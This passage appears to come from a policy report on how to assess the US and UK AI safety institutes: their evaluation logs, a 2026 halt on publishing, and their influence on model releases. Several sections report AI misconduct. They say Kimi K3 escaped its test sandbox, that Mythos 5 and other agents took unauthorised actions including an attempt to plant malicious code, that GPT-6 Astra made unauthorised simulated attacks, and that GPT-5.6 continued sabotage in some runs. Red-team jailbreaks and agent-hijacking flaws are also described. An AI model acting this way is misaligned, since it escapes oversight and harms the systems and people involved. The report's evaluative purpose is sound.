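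A British law would only partly help. Parliament could require developers to submit a model for testing before selling it in Britain, which would stop a company from refusing for its own convenience. But if the US government forbade the company to share the model, the company would have to break one country's law or stay out of the British market until the dispute ended. The danger for the US centre is that its own government, which can help it obtain American models, could send them to another agency instead.

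## Reading the record of evaluations

Published evaluations are the best public evidence of how well an institute tests the models it obtains. Both institutes keep some of their work private, so an assessor also has to estimate how much is missing and why.

### Building a log

A simple log has one row for each published evaluation, with columns for the model, its developer, the publication date, whether testing took place before release, the risks covered, the method, the sample size, and whether another team could repeat the test.

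Even the release date can be ambiguous. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the model's parameters by 27 July. The two institutes posted a joint cyber evaluation on 23 July, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). That was a week after the model's release but four days before the planned date for its parameters, so the log should have both dates.

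Sample size matters because a striking result can come from very few attempts. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones, the UK institute's 32-step simulated attack, in one of ten attempts. The two most reliable models in earlier tests had completed it in six and seven of ten. If the attempts are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is 0.3% to 45% for one success, 26% to 88% for six, and 35% to 93% for seven. Ten attempts are therefore too few to show which of the two earlier models is better. The average number of steps uses more of the data. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, the most capable American models 28.5, and GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, 11.

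To judge whether another team could repeat a test, an assessor needs to know the software, the token limit, which safeguards were on, and whether the questions are public. Small differences in settings can change a score. In ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, a model must turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in the US centre's report on that model and 24% in the joint evaluation of Kimi K3. The 2.6-point gap is almost three times the report's stated margin of 0.9 points. Different settings could explain the gap, which readers could notice only because both scores were public.

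### The American log

The first two rows are the baseline. The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet covered biology, cyber, software and safety, according to MLex. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) assessed o1 on biological capabilities, cyber capabilities, and software and AI development.

| Model (developer) | Posted | Days after release | Tested before release? | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded (Anthropic) | 19 November 2024 | 28 | Yes | Biology, cyber, software, safeguards |
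| o1 (OpenAI) | December 2024 | 26 or fewer | Yes | Biology, cyber, software and AI development |
| R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 (DeepSeek) | 30 September 2025 | Varies | No | General skills, cyber, security flaws, censorship |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | 12 December 2025 | 36 | No | General skills, cyber, censorship |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | 1 May 2026 | Unknown | No | General skills, cyber |
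| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 17 July 2026 | 31 | No | General skills, cyber, agent hijacking, safeguards |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI), with the UK | 23 July 2026 | 7 | No | Cyber |

"General skills" here means software, science and mathematics. The table leaves out the 2024 exercise on Llama 3.1, which the institutes ran mainly to practise testing together.

Every full report the centre has published since its renaming in June 2025 has been about a Chinese model that was already released. It appears to have published no report devoted to an American company's model since o1. That change came at least a year before anyone reported an order to stop publishing, so the order can't have caused it.

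#### DeepSeek V4 Pro

The evaluation work is good. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) describes nine benchmarks in five subjects. DeepSeek's own tests had shown the model performing as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI found its performance closer to that of GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

The centre reached that estimate with item response theory, a statistical method from exam design. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Model *i* has an ability θᵢ and task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the model's chance of solving the task is

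p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

The centre finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, then puts the abilities on a scale where 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of success by about 10. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of tasks on which DeepSeek V4 Pro had an even chance. But the centre gives its five subjects equal weight, so a model that was excellent at hacking and poor at mathematics could get a mediocre score that hides its skill at hacking.

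Two of the nine benchmarks used questions that developers were unlikely to have trained on. On one, a private software test called PortBench, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On GPQA-Diamond, a public science test, the gap was only 6 points. DeepSeek may have trained its model on material that resembled the public questions. But the model also did badly on hacking challenges from a public platform, so it may instead be weak at long tasks that require tools.

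The centre committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, so it could not have picked only those that made the Chinese model look bad. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly. Its limit of 1 million weighted tokens for hacking tasks was low by the standards of the UK institute's research, so the hacking scores may understate what both the American and Chinese models can do.

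#### GLM-5.2

CAISI's 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) has more on safeguards. A second sheet in the log, with one line per test, makes it easier to see which results outsiders could repeat.

| Test | Size | Questions public? |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (building attacks) | 41 flaws | Yes |
| CTF-Archive (hacking challenges) | 285 challenges | Yes |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 489 problems | Yes |
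| Three mathematics tests | 143 problems in all | Yes |
| PortBench (translating programs) | Not stated | No |
| HijackEval (hijacking of agents) | 4 attacker tasks, 3 routes of attack | No |
| Cyber safeguards | 30 requests | No |
| Biology safeguards | Not stated | No |

GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 cyber requests, which all had an openly malicious purpose. The centre then gave it ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve building attacks but don't mention a malicious purpose, and it refused none of them. A log that recorded only "safeguards tested" wouldn't include this difference.

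The biology result is much weaker evidence. The model answered sensitive questions more often than American models did, but the centre measured only whether it answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were correct. The 2024 reports included tests of biological capabilities, but the centre seems to have published none since.

The report also compares GLM-5.2 with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, all with their system-level safeguards off. The public versions have those safeguards on, so the developers must have given the centre special access. A log that listed only report titles would miss the centre's tests of these Anthropic and OpenAI models.

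### What share has the centre published?

On 5 May 2026, the centre said it had completed more than 40 evaluations. ExecutiveGov (2026) reports this correctly, but The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) states that the centre had published more than 40. The centre had published only a small share of them, so this mistake makes the later halt look like the end of a large public series.

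The log has five reports by 5 May. That is 12.5% of 40, and the true share would be slightly lower because the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations. The share depends on what counts as one evaluation.

| Way of counting | Published by 5 May 2026 | Share of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports since the June 2025 renaming | 3 | 7.5% |
| All reports since November 2024 | 5 | 12.5% |
| Models that were the main subject of a report | 7 | 17.5% |

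The centre hasn't defined "evaluation" and may use the term very broadly. The chart in its DeepSeek V4 Pro report used results from 35 models. If the centre counted each of those as an evaluation, many of the 40 were routine benchmark runs, and it withheld far fewer full reports than the percentages suggest.

Adding the two July reports would give seven reports out of 40 tests, or 17.5%, but this would compare July's count of publications with May's count of tests. Including them requires a newer total for the tests as well.

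An assessor also can't rely on a single official list. NIST's list of the centre's postings from early June 2026 leaves out the evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking. In late November, the news section of the centre's own page included its work on GLM-5.2 but not its later work on Kimi K3.

### The June 2026 halt

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Trump administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told the centre to pause its public reports on models while they carried out Trump's new order on AI security. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story. The reported reason was growing concern that people could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The centre would continue to evaluate models internally.

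The Journal relied on unnamed sources, and the White House gave it only a general statement that many agencies contribute to Trump's AI agenda. Later letters from members of Congress cite the Journal, so they add little independent evidence that the instruction existed.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, objected on 26 June in a letter to Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios. Budd (2026) supported a role for the National Security Agency in testing, but argued that published findings help other researchers and that the centre's reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He asked the White House to let the centre publish "to the extent possible". His office released the letter four days later as *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026).

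#### Was the halt partial?

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, a week after the Journal's story. The centre completed its assessment on 8 July and posted it on 17 July, according to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). The joint evaluation of Kimi K3 followed six days later. Two reports within seven weeks of the story rule out a complete and continuous halt.

Officials may have allowed exceptions for Chinese models, or lifted the halt in July and restored it afterwards. The first seems more likely, because both July reports were about Chinese models and the administration had asked the centre to assess China's progress. But the GLM-5.2 report also includes an American result, Mythos Preview's score of 57.2% on ExploitBench, although Mythos was one of the models that had reportedly prompted the halt. The instruction probably applied to reports devoted to American models, and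 officials decided the rest case by case, though only the text of the instruction could settle this.

On 8 November the Associated Press still reported that the centre "has stopped publishing its research", in a story that also appears as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). That claim was too broad, since NIST had issued practices for incidents with AI agents in October. On 24 November NIST also posted the centre's draft guidance on measuring how far AI helps its users, with comments open until 22 February. Neither document evaluates a model, and no model evaluation appears to have come out after July, so the Associated Press was right if it meant model evaluations.

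On 8 November, 108 days had passed since the Kimi K3 evaluation. The centre had gone longer than that without publishing an evaluation before, for 140 days between December 2025 and May 2026, and nobody had reported an instruction to stop during that period. The length of the new gap alone would have given a reader who didn't know about the Journal's story little reason to be suspicious.

The stated reason for the pause should also have weakened by then, because the White House announced on 3 August that it had finalised its voluntary testing framework. But it disclosed neither the document nor the date when companies would start to use it, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). Officials could therefore argue that they were still carrying out the order.

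#### The missing censorship results

Other results disappeared at a different time, and possibly for a different reason. In November 2025 the centre tested whether Kimi K2 Thinking repeated Chinese Communist Party talking points. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reports that the model agreed with about 26% of them when asked in Chinese and 7% in English. Trump's AI Action Plan had directed the centre to do such research and publish it "as appropriate".

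Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party, complained in August that the centre no longer published these results. Khanna (2026) asked the Commerce Secretary why the centre couldn't publish its assessments and whether it would test future Chinese models for propaganda. The GLM-5.2 report has no censorship test, but neither does the report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, which came out more than five weeks before the Journal's story, so the June instruction doesn't explain the change. The centre may have dropped the test, or kept running it without publishing the results.

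### The British log

The UK institute publishes in more varied forms, which makes its output harder to count. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 combines results from many tests. To avoid counting one report as dozens of new evaluations, an assessor should give it a single row and add rows only for models whose names and scores it provides.

Cyber evaluations, including tests of Claude Mythos Preview, take up much of the 2026 log. For each one, the log should give the number of runs as well as the best result. Four publicly released closed models had completed The Last Ones before Kimi K3 did, so a single success on it no longer distinguishes the strongest models, and how often a model succeeds is now more informative.

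The institute's research on token limits belongs in a separate list because it was mainly about testing methods. The joint evaluation of Kimi K3 belongs in both countries' logs but counts only once in a combined total.

In August and September 2026 the institute reported on AI agents that took actions nobody had authorised. In the September results, the pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra carried out attacks in a simulation. Such tests measure what an agent chooses to do, so the log needs to include the agent's instructions. Attacking a system after a vague instruction to "get the data" is less worrying than attacking it after an explicit order to stay away.

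| Subject | US centre, June 2025 onwards | UK institute, February 2025 onwards |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes |
| Biology | Safeguards only | Yes |
| Hijacking of agents by outsiders | Yes | Not established |
| Chinese censorship | To December 2025 | Not a stated subject |
| Persuasion | No | Yes |
| Agents' unauthorised actions | Guidance, but no published model test | Yes |

The table covers published work. By the thresholds set earlier, the UK institute's evaluations count as "kept", because it has tested new frontier models, at least one of them before release, and has added subjects since 2024. The published American record would count as "reduced", because it includes no tests of biological capabilities and no tests before release. The centre may have run both kinds of test privately, so the entry for its actual testing should be "unknown". It was still testing frontier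 models in July 2026, well within the one-year limit, so "lost" does not apply.

Nobody can calculate a British share to compare with the 12.5%, because the British government gives the number of models tested (more than 30), while the American figure is for evaluations. One model can go through several evaluations, and the *Trends Report* may include results for models that never had their own report.

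### What silence can mean

If an institute publishes nothing for six months, it may have stopped testing, or its testing may have become classified. It may also be sending its results only to developers, or waiting for an official to approve finished reports. Different evidence supports each explanation.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Testing has stopped | Computing use has fallen sharply; testers have left or moved to other work |
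| Testing has become classified | More staff have security clearance; members of Congress with clearance have seen new results |
| Results go only to developers | Developers' system cards describe the institute's findings; developers hold dated reports from it |
| Officials are holding reports back | The institute has finished reports with dates on them and requests for approval |

System cards are the easiest of these to check. A card can show that a test happened even when it leaves out the results, as OpenAI's did for o1. According to Transformer, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6, like Anthropic's for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, listed several vulnerabilities reported by the UK institute and none reported by the US centre. The lack of US findings makes it less likely that the centre was sending developers many important findings about those models. It isn't strong evidence that the centre had stopped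 testing, since it was reportedly still testing in July.

Later reports can reveal evaluations that were not reported at the time. The GLM-5.2 report, for example, showed that the centre had tested Opus 4.8, which had no report of its own. An assessor should therefore check the comparison tables in each new report for models that are missing from the log. This method works only if the institute publishes again.

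Classification seems unlikely to fully explain the record after July, because the centre's official task is to lead "unclassified evaluations". If all of its work had become secret, its official task list would be badly out of date. Some of the work could still be classified. Trump's June order set up a classified process for testing models' cyber abilities, the access agreements of May 2026 allow classified work, and the centre may help other agencies with secret tests.

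A records request might settle some of these questions, though an early attempt was disappointing. The campaign group Protect Democracy asked for records on the White House's secret testing framework and sued to get them. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the government sent 132 pages, but they revealed very little. A narrower request might do better, such as one for the number of models tested each month and the start and finish dates of each test. Those records would show whether work had stopped and be of almost no use to an attacker.

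### Security and outside checking

The best argument for secrecy is that a detailed evaluation can help an attacker. If a report explains how testers got past a model's safeguards, attackers can use the same method until the developer fixes the flaw. A hostile government could use even a bare score to decide which model is most worth stealing. Test questions, such as DualChem's, also have to stay private to remain useful. And a company may show testers more of an unreleased model if it knows that its competitors won't read about it.

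These concerns justify withholding some details, but not whole reports. The centre struck a good compromise in its work on GLM-5.2 by publishing its scores, settings and margins of error while withholding its biological questions and its private software test. Readers could check much of the work, and the report gave very little help to anyone who wanted to make a weapon. If a report describes an unrepaired fault, an institute could publish it after a fixed delay.

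Secrecy is also less useful for open-weight models, which outsiders can test for themselves. According to Khanna's letter, Kimi K3 escaped from its test environment onto the open internet in August, during an outside researcher's tests. The joint government evaluation had found that the model's safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting attacks, but it reported no escape. The outside test could have gone ahead even if the two institutes had kept their evaluation secret.

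Secrecy does much more harm when the model is closed. Few outsiders can test a version with its safeguards off, so a government's result may be the only independent one. If the testers set the token limit too low or misread a log, nobody else will be able to notice. Businesses and other agencies choosing a model also can't use a result they never see. The June halt seems to have covered the closed American models.

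If officials decide that a full report on a closed model is too dangerous to publish, they could still let a few qualified outsiders read it, such as members of Congress with security clearance or testers from the UK institute, which already works with the US centre. These readers could find mistakes without giving attackers the details. Private review wouldn't help businesses choose a model, and the public would still have to trust the readers' judgement, so it is a poor substitute for publishing a report that is safe to release.

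## Tracing influence on release decisions

Whether an evaluation was published does not show whether it changed a release. To credit an institute with influence, an assessor needs evidence that the institute found something, that the developer or a minister learned of it, that a safeguard or release plan then changed, and that the change would probably not have happened otherwise.

### The documents that would prove each link

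| Link | Document that would prove it | Weaker evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The institute found something | A dated test report naming the version of the model | An announcement that testing took place |
| Someone able to act learned of it | The message or meeting record that delivered the result | An agreement to share results |
| A safeguard or release plan changed | A repair record, or release plans from before and after the finding | An undated repair in a system card |
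| The change would not have happened otherwise | The developer's list of known faults, or a minister's decision paper | The developer's statement that the finding prompted the change |

An institute's influence on a release decision is usually the hardest link to prove. Suppose an institute's tester gets past a model's safeguards on 5 March, the developer strengthens them on 12 March, and the model comes out on 20 March. If the developer's own staff had already reported the same fault on 2 March, the institute's report probably made little difference, even though the later dates suggest that it caused the repair.

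A claim of influence requires all four links to hold, so their probabilities multiply. An assessor might be 95% sure of the finding, 90% sure that it reached the developer, 90% sure that a repair followed, and 50% sure that the developer wouldn't have made the repair anyway. If each figure assumes that the earlier links hold, the chance that the institute made the difference is about 38%. Another announcement that the test took place would barely raise that chance, because the assessor was already 95% sure of the finding.

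Most of the best documents are private, but a member of Congress or Parliament could get much of the missing evidence by asking for three dates for each finding: when the institute reported it, when the developer fixed it, and when the model was released. Whoever answers could give these dates without describing the fault.

### From no effect to a cancelled release

| Level | What happened | What it can be confused with |
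|---|---|---|
| No visible effect | The developer acknowledged a test but announced no change | A private repair |
| Fix | The developer repaired a safeguard or product, and the release went ahead | An update it had already planned |
| Delay or restriction | The model came out later, or to fewer people, than planned | A model that wasn't ready, or a limited launch planned from the start |
| Cancelled release | The developer dropped the model | A postponement with no new date |

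The joint tests of late 2024 had no visible effect on release decisions, so the baseline is the lowest level of influence. Delays are particularly hard to identify because developers often don't announce release dates in advance. Only a release plan dated before the finding can show that the release date moved.

The level describes the size of the change, not the strength of the evidence. A well-documented fix is better evidence of an institute's capacity than a rumour that it stopped a release. A fix can also do more good than a delay, for example if it protects millions of users and the delay lasts only a week.

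### The fixes reported in September 2025

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both published accounts of their work with the institutes. The clearest case is in OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), which describes two flaws that the US centre's staff found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. Under certain conditions, a sophisticated attacker could have used the flaws to take control of the user's session. The centre's demonstration attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

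This account has evidence for all four links, but all of that evidence comes from OpenAI. The company might have found the flaws later, but they were hard to recognise. The centre's team first thought nobody could exploit them, and learned otherwise only by combining ordinary hacking with an attack on the AI agent.

The centre had early access to ChatGPT Agent but attacked the released version, so this fix had no effect on the launch. The fix is still good evidence of capacity after the first American renaming. In July 2025, a month after the centre became CAISI, its staff found a serious fault and got it repaired.

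The UK institute's work with OpenAI was longer and closer to the release decisions. From May 2025, its staff attacked the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, which came out in July and August. The two teams met about once a week, and the institute sent more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded by changing its products, policy enforcement, and classifier training. Some of these changes probably came before a launch, but OpenAI doesn't date them individually and describes the work as continuous rather than tied to one release. According to OpenAI, the institute believed the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, anyone developing an attack that worked across many requests would have set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned them.

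Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) credits the two institutes jointly. Both tested several versions of the company's classifiers, before and after release, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. One universal jailbreak led Anthropic to redesign its safeguards instead of patching the single fault. That is the largest change in either company's account, but Anthropic attributes the finding to government testers without saying which institute found it, so crediting each institute with a success would count one redesign twice. The account also covers a whole year without dating the findings, so some of the American ones may predate the US institute's renaming.

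The two institutes' publicity for these accounts adds no independent evidence. The UK AI Security Institute directed readers to both posts the day they appeared, and NIST later cited them as descriptions of "concrete security improvements" resulting from the US centre's work. The companies' posts may not be fully independent of each other either, since they came out on the same day and cover the same partners.

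### Checking the 2026 system cards

Transformer reports that the cards for GPT-5.6 and for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 include several British findings and no American ones. Readers can easily check this against the cards' contents pages.

| System card | Sections on the UK institute's tests | Sections on the US centre's tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | At least one, on cyber capabilities | At least one, on cyber capabilities |
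| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Four: cyber capabilities, robustness, alignment, monitorability | None |
| GPT-5.6 (July 2026) | Four: cyber capabilities, alignment, monitorability, safeguards | None |

Alignment here means whether the model behaves as its developer intends, and monitorability means how easily people can detect when it doesn't. Most of these sections are about the model's abilities and behaviour, so counting them doesn't give the number of vulnerabilities. But OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) credits the UK institute with several universal jailbreaks. Readers can look for vulnerabilities in the robustness section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The contents pages therefore support the contrast between the two institutes, but they can't be used to confirm the number of vulnerabilities in Anthropic's card.

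Transformer doesn't mention OpenAI's earlier card for GPT-5.5, which has a separate section on the US centre. If that section was in the card at launch, the centre had tested GPT-5.5 before its release. This would be the best evidence so far that a developer gave the centre a named model early in 2026, though it would cover only one developer.

The change between April and June could mean that the centre stopped finding anything worth reporting. It could also stem from the White House's reported instruction to stop publishing, which became public on 9 June, the date of Anthropic's card. If the instruction also covered results in developers' documents, it could explain both missing sections, so the two cards should not count as independent signs of decline. Anthropic's card could also lack the centre's results for another reason, such as late access to the models.

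A missing section doesn't prove that no testing took place. Anthropic's page on voluntary commitments lists the US centre among its outside evaluators. The UK institute still appears in new cards, and the July card for Claude Opus 5 includes the institute's cyber tests.

#### What the GPT-5.6 fixes achieved

The UK institute tested GPT-5.6's safeguards in rounds, reporting jailbreaks to OpenAI, which improved the system in response. In every round the testers found universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks, often within hours, and these appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact. By launch, OpenAI had "worked to reproduce and mitigate" the reported jailbreaks, but the institute still expected further testing to find similar ones.

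OpenAI makes a stronger claim about the four private firms that also tested the safeguards, saying it mitigated all of their findings before launch. An assessor should record the British case as a fix with an uncertain result. OpenAI released the model anyway, but its section on this testing includes no advice from the institute on whether to wait, so it isn't clear that OpenAI rejected the institute's view.

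### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the US centre's parent department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to its new model, days after the centre seems to have tested it. Reporting on how officials reached the decision suggests that the centre had less influence than this timing implies.

The Commerce Department issued the order on 12 June, but according to Transformer, the decision came out of a struggle between people close to the President. They included former AI adviser David Sacks, Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick apparently had less influence. Transformer also cites Politico's list of seven officials who took part in the White House's first response to Mythos, none of whom worked for the centre.

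The centre's director, Chris Fall, was "reportedly briefed" on the model's technical capabilities. This means he received information, which is different from giving the centre's results to the people making the decision. His technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials took place on the Monday after that first response. Transformer gives no date, but if the response was the order of Friday 12 June, the meetings were on 15 June. That would have been too late to cause the restriction but early enough to affect its removal, which was complete by 30 June.

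Transformer's account of the removal also centres on politicians. Bessent and Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access, while Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, pushed for terms friendlier to industry. Transformer concludes that the centre's evaluations apparently had little influence. This is moderate evidence, since it comes from a single article that argues for giving the centre more authority, and that argument is stronger if the centre was sidelined. But the article's description of who took part is specific enough for Congress to check.

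The decision papers for the order and its removal would be the best evidence. If the paper for the order cited the centre's test, the centre would have influenced a restriction even though others made the decision. If neither paper mentioned the test, the centre would have had access to the model and perhaps a sound result, but no visible effect on its own department.

### The delayed approval of GPT-5.6

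The government's role in GPT-5.6 was less formal. According to reports at the time, the White House's cyber and science offices asked OpenAI to limit the release. The security company NeuralTrust dates the limited preview to 26 June, and OpenAI described the models as broadly available in the version of its card dated 13 days later, 9 July. Transformer reports that the US centre was only peripherally involved in delaying and approving the model.

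Even the government's effect on the release date is hard to measure. OpenAI's private testers got access on 3 June and worked for more than a month, so they were still testing after the preview began. The request may have delayed the full release by up to 13 days if OpenAI had planned it for 26 June, but it may not have caused any delay if OpenAI had always planned to finish this testing first. OpenAI's release plan from early June would show which it had planned.

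OpenAI published a version of the card with the preview, so an assessor could also compare that version with the July one. If OpenAI added new British findings or stronger safeguards in between, the delay gave the institute's work time to have an effect, but this would not show that the institute caused the delay.

Both the Mythos and GPT-5.6 decisions involved the office of Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The administration replaced him in November with Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. If the centre's results had reached the White House mainly through his staff, the centre would have to re-establish that route with hers.

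### Has a British finding changed a release?

The AI Security Institute claims that its access lets it support developers' "safety-related decisions". That could mean fixing a problem as easily as delaying a release, so the claim doesn't show that the institute has changed a release date.

Anthropic's release of Mythos 5 may be a case of restriction. The company offered the model to vetted partners and released Fable 5, a version with extra safeguards, to the public. The UK institute had tested early versions and judged the model capable of attacking small, weakly defended company networks. Anthropic also reports that outside evaluators' work contributes to its launch decisions.

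Anthropic attributes the additional cyber safeguards to the model's performance on "our evaluations", and its own tests had already shown very strong hacking skills. The British result may have made the company more confident in a decision it would have made anyway. An internal launch document written before the British results arrived could show otherwise if it contained a plan for a wider release.

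The institute's work on Mythos 5 after that launch preceded a different kind of change, in which Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened its monitoring. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) describes 122 test runs in which AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions, 17 involving Mythos 5. One agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, but a human rejected it. Anthropic acknowledged failures in both the security controls and the model's behaviour.

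That is a change in how Anthropic tests models, and it doesn't fit any of the four levels because no release changed. The British finding was probably only part of the cause. Anthropic had already reported three other incidents on 30 July in which its models got into real computer systems, so it had good reason to tighten its controls anyway.

Mythos 5.1 followed weeks later, and Anthropic withheld it from the institute. Ticong points out that Anthropic had let the institute test Mythos 5 even though only selected American organisations could use that model. The institute had just reported an embarrassing failure, but the timing alone doesn't show that Anthropic was punishing the institute. Whatever the reason, the institute could not find faults in Mythos 5.1 in time for Anthropic to fix them before launch.

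GPT-6 Astra is a more promising case, because the institute tested it before its public release and later published evidence that the model would carry out unauthorised attacks in a simulation. It is not known whether this finding changed the date or scope of the release. The publication date doesn't show when OpenAI learned of the results, since it could have received them weeks earlier. To establish influence, the institute would need to show when it delivered the results, and OpenAI would need to disclose its release plans from before and after that date. A limited launch would not prove influence, because OpenAI's own tests or the American government's review could also explain it.

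### Other explanations for credited fixes and missing credits

#### The developer found the fault itself

Developers do a lot of their own testing. OpenAI reports more than 5,000 hours of testing across three campaigns for its biological safeguards in 2025, as well as work with other outside partners. It used over 700,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by an AI chip) to search automatically for universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6. The best one it found worked on 10% of a set of hacking tasks at first and on none after repairs.

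This explanation weakens only the claim that the change would not have happened otherwise. It weakens that claim a lot for the restriction of Mythos 5, which Anthropic attributes to its own results. It weakens the claim less for GPT-5.6, because the UK institute found jailbreaks in every round despite OpenAI's very large search. Some of those jailbreaks were probably new to OpenAI, although some of the institute's rounds may have come before OpenAI finished its search.

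A developer's fault list would allow a direct count of the institute's contribution. Suppose an institute reports 12 faults, 9 of them new to the developer. If the developer would have found 3 of those 9 before launch anyway, the institute's lasting contribution was 6 repairs. Finding the other 3 sooner may also have been useful, particularly if the release was close.

The number of faults the British testers found overstates how many an attacker would soon have used, because OpenAI gave the testers special access. It showed them its safety monitor's reasoning and turned off the system that would have banned them. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the faults would have been much harder for an ordinary attacker to find. Fixing them still made the product safer.

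#### The developer wanted publicity

A company can benefit from announcing that government experts helped secure its product. OpenAI also has a policy reason to make the US centre look useful, because it wants a stronger centre as part of a single national safety regime.

General praise for a partnership therefore deserves little weight, while specific admissions deserve more because they can embarrass the company. OpenAI disclosed that attackers could have taken over ChatGPT Agent sessions, and that British testers repeatedly broke GPT-5.6's safeguards within hours. A company interested only in publicity would probably have left out both. Developers who want good publicity are more likely to distort the record by hiding failures, since they have little reason to announce that they ignored a warning.

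Publicity also makes the lack of credits to the American centre in 2026 slightly more informative. OpenAI wanted the government to strengthen the centre, so it had a reason to credit the centre with any useful finding in GPT-5.6. It gave no such credit, which suggests that the centre found nothing useful or that OpenAI could not disclose the finding.

#### The finding is confidential

Confidentiality can hide real influence. OpenAI describes the safeguards part of its card as a public summary of an internal report containing details that could help attackers. The US centre's findings could be in that report, or in classified papers that OpenAI can't cite.

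This possibility greatly weakens any claim that the centre had no influence in 2026, but it doesn't show that the centre had any. The right entry for its influence on developers that year is therefore "unknown". A dated list of its reports to developers would be enough to improve on that entry, even if the list left out the faults reported.

### Is influence a fair test?

Neither institute can order a developer to delay a release, so it would be unfair to mark down an institute just because a company ignored its warning. It would also be unfair to count a good test as a failure of influence because it found nothing to correct. For example, the UK institute found no confirmed case of sabotage when it had GPT-5.6 do AI safety research without prompting it towards sabotage. In a separate test, where sabotage was already under way, the model actively continued it in about 1% of runs.

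Counting only changes would also give the institutes bad incentives. Staff could report many trivial faults if ministers judged their institute by its number of fixes, or exaggerate the danger if ministers judged it by delays. A better measure is the share of serious findings that developers answered, and how long each answer took. A reasoned refusal would count as an answer, because it shows that someone able to act had considered the finding.

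The opposing argument is that governments created these institutes to inform decisions, so an institute that nobody consults is of little use. The threshold set earlier allows for both concerns by requiring only that developers and officials receive results in time to act. The UK institute meets this threshold for developers, because OpenAI received the institute's findings on GPT-5.6 before launch. There is less evidence on officials, but Transformer reports that the institute feeds into regulatory regimes and works with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's authority on cyber defence. "Kept" is therefore a reasonable entry for British influence.

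In the Mythos case, the US centre had no legal power to restrict the model, but the department above it did and used it. This weakens the centre's lack of power as an excuse, because a sound evaluation only had to reach officials in its own department. If the centre had a relevant result before 12 June and those officials never considered it, the government failed to make proper use of its own experts, and new legal powers over developers would not have fixed that.

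## Checking who controls the institute and where its work has gone

No law obliges the US Commerce Department to consult its testing centre, or even to keep it. An institute in that position could lose its independence or its main task while it still had good staff, enough money and a long list of evaluations. An assessor should therefore also check whether a law protects the institute, who can direct or silence it, and whether another body has taken over its tasks.

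### Whether a law protects the institute

Neither institute appears to have a statute of its own. The US centre had no formal authorisation from Congress in June 2026, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The executive branch created the centre and can rename, move or close it without a vote in Congress. British ministers renamed their institute by announcement and later moved it from DSIT to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

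The American position is firmly established only up to 17 September 2026. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the House bills that would change it had reached the floor by then. Representative Jay Obernolte hoped to combine them for a floor vote in December. A bill passed by the House that month would also need the Senate's approval and the President's signature, so the centre very probably still had no statute in December. An assessor can confirm this in the public record of the main bill, H.R. 9363, and can check the British position in the official database of Acts of Parliament.

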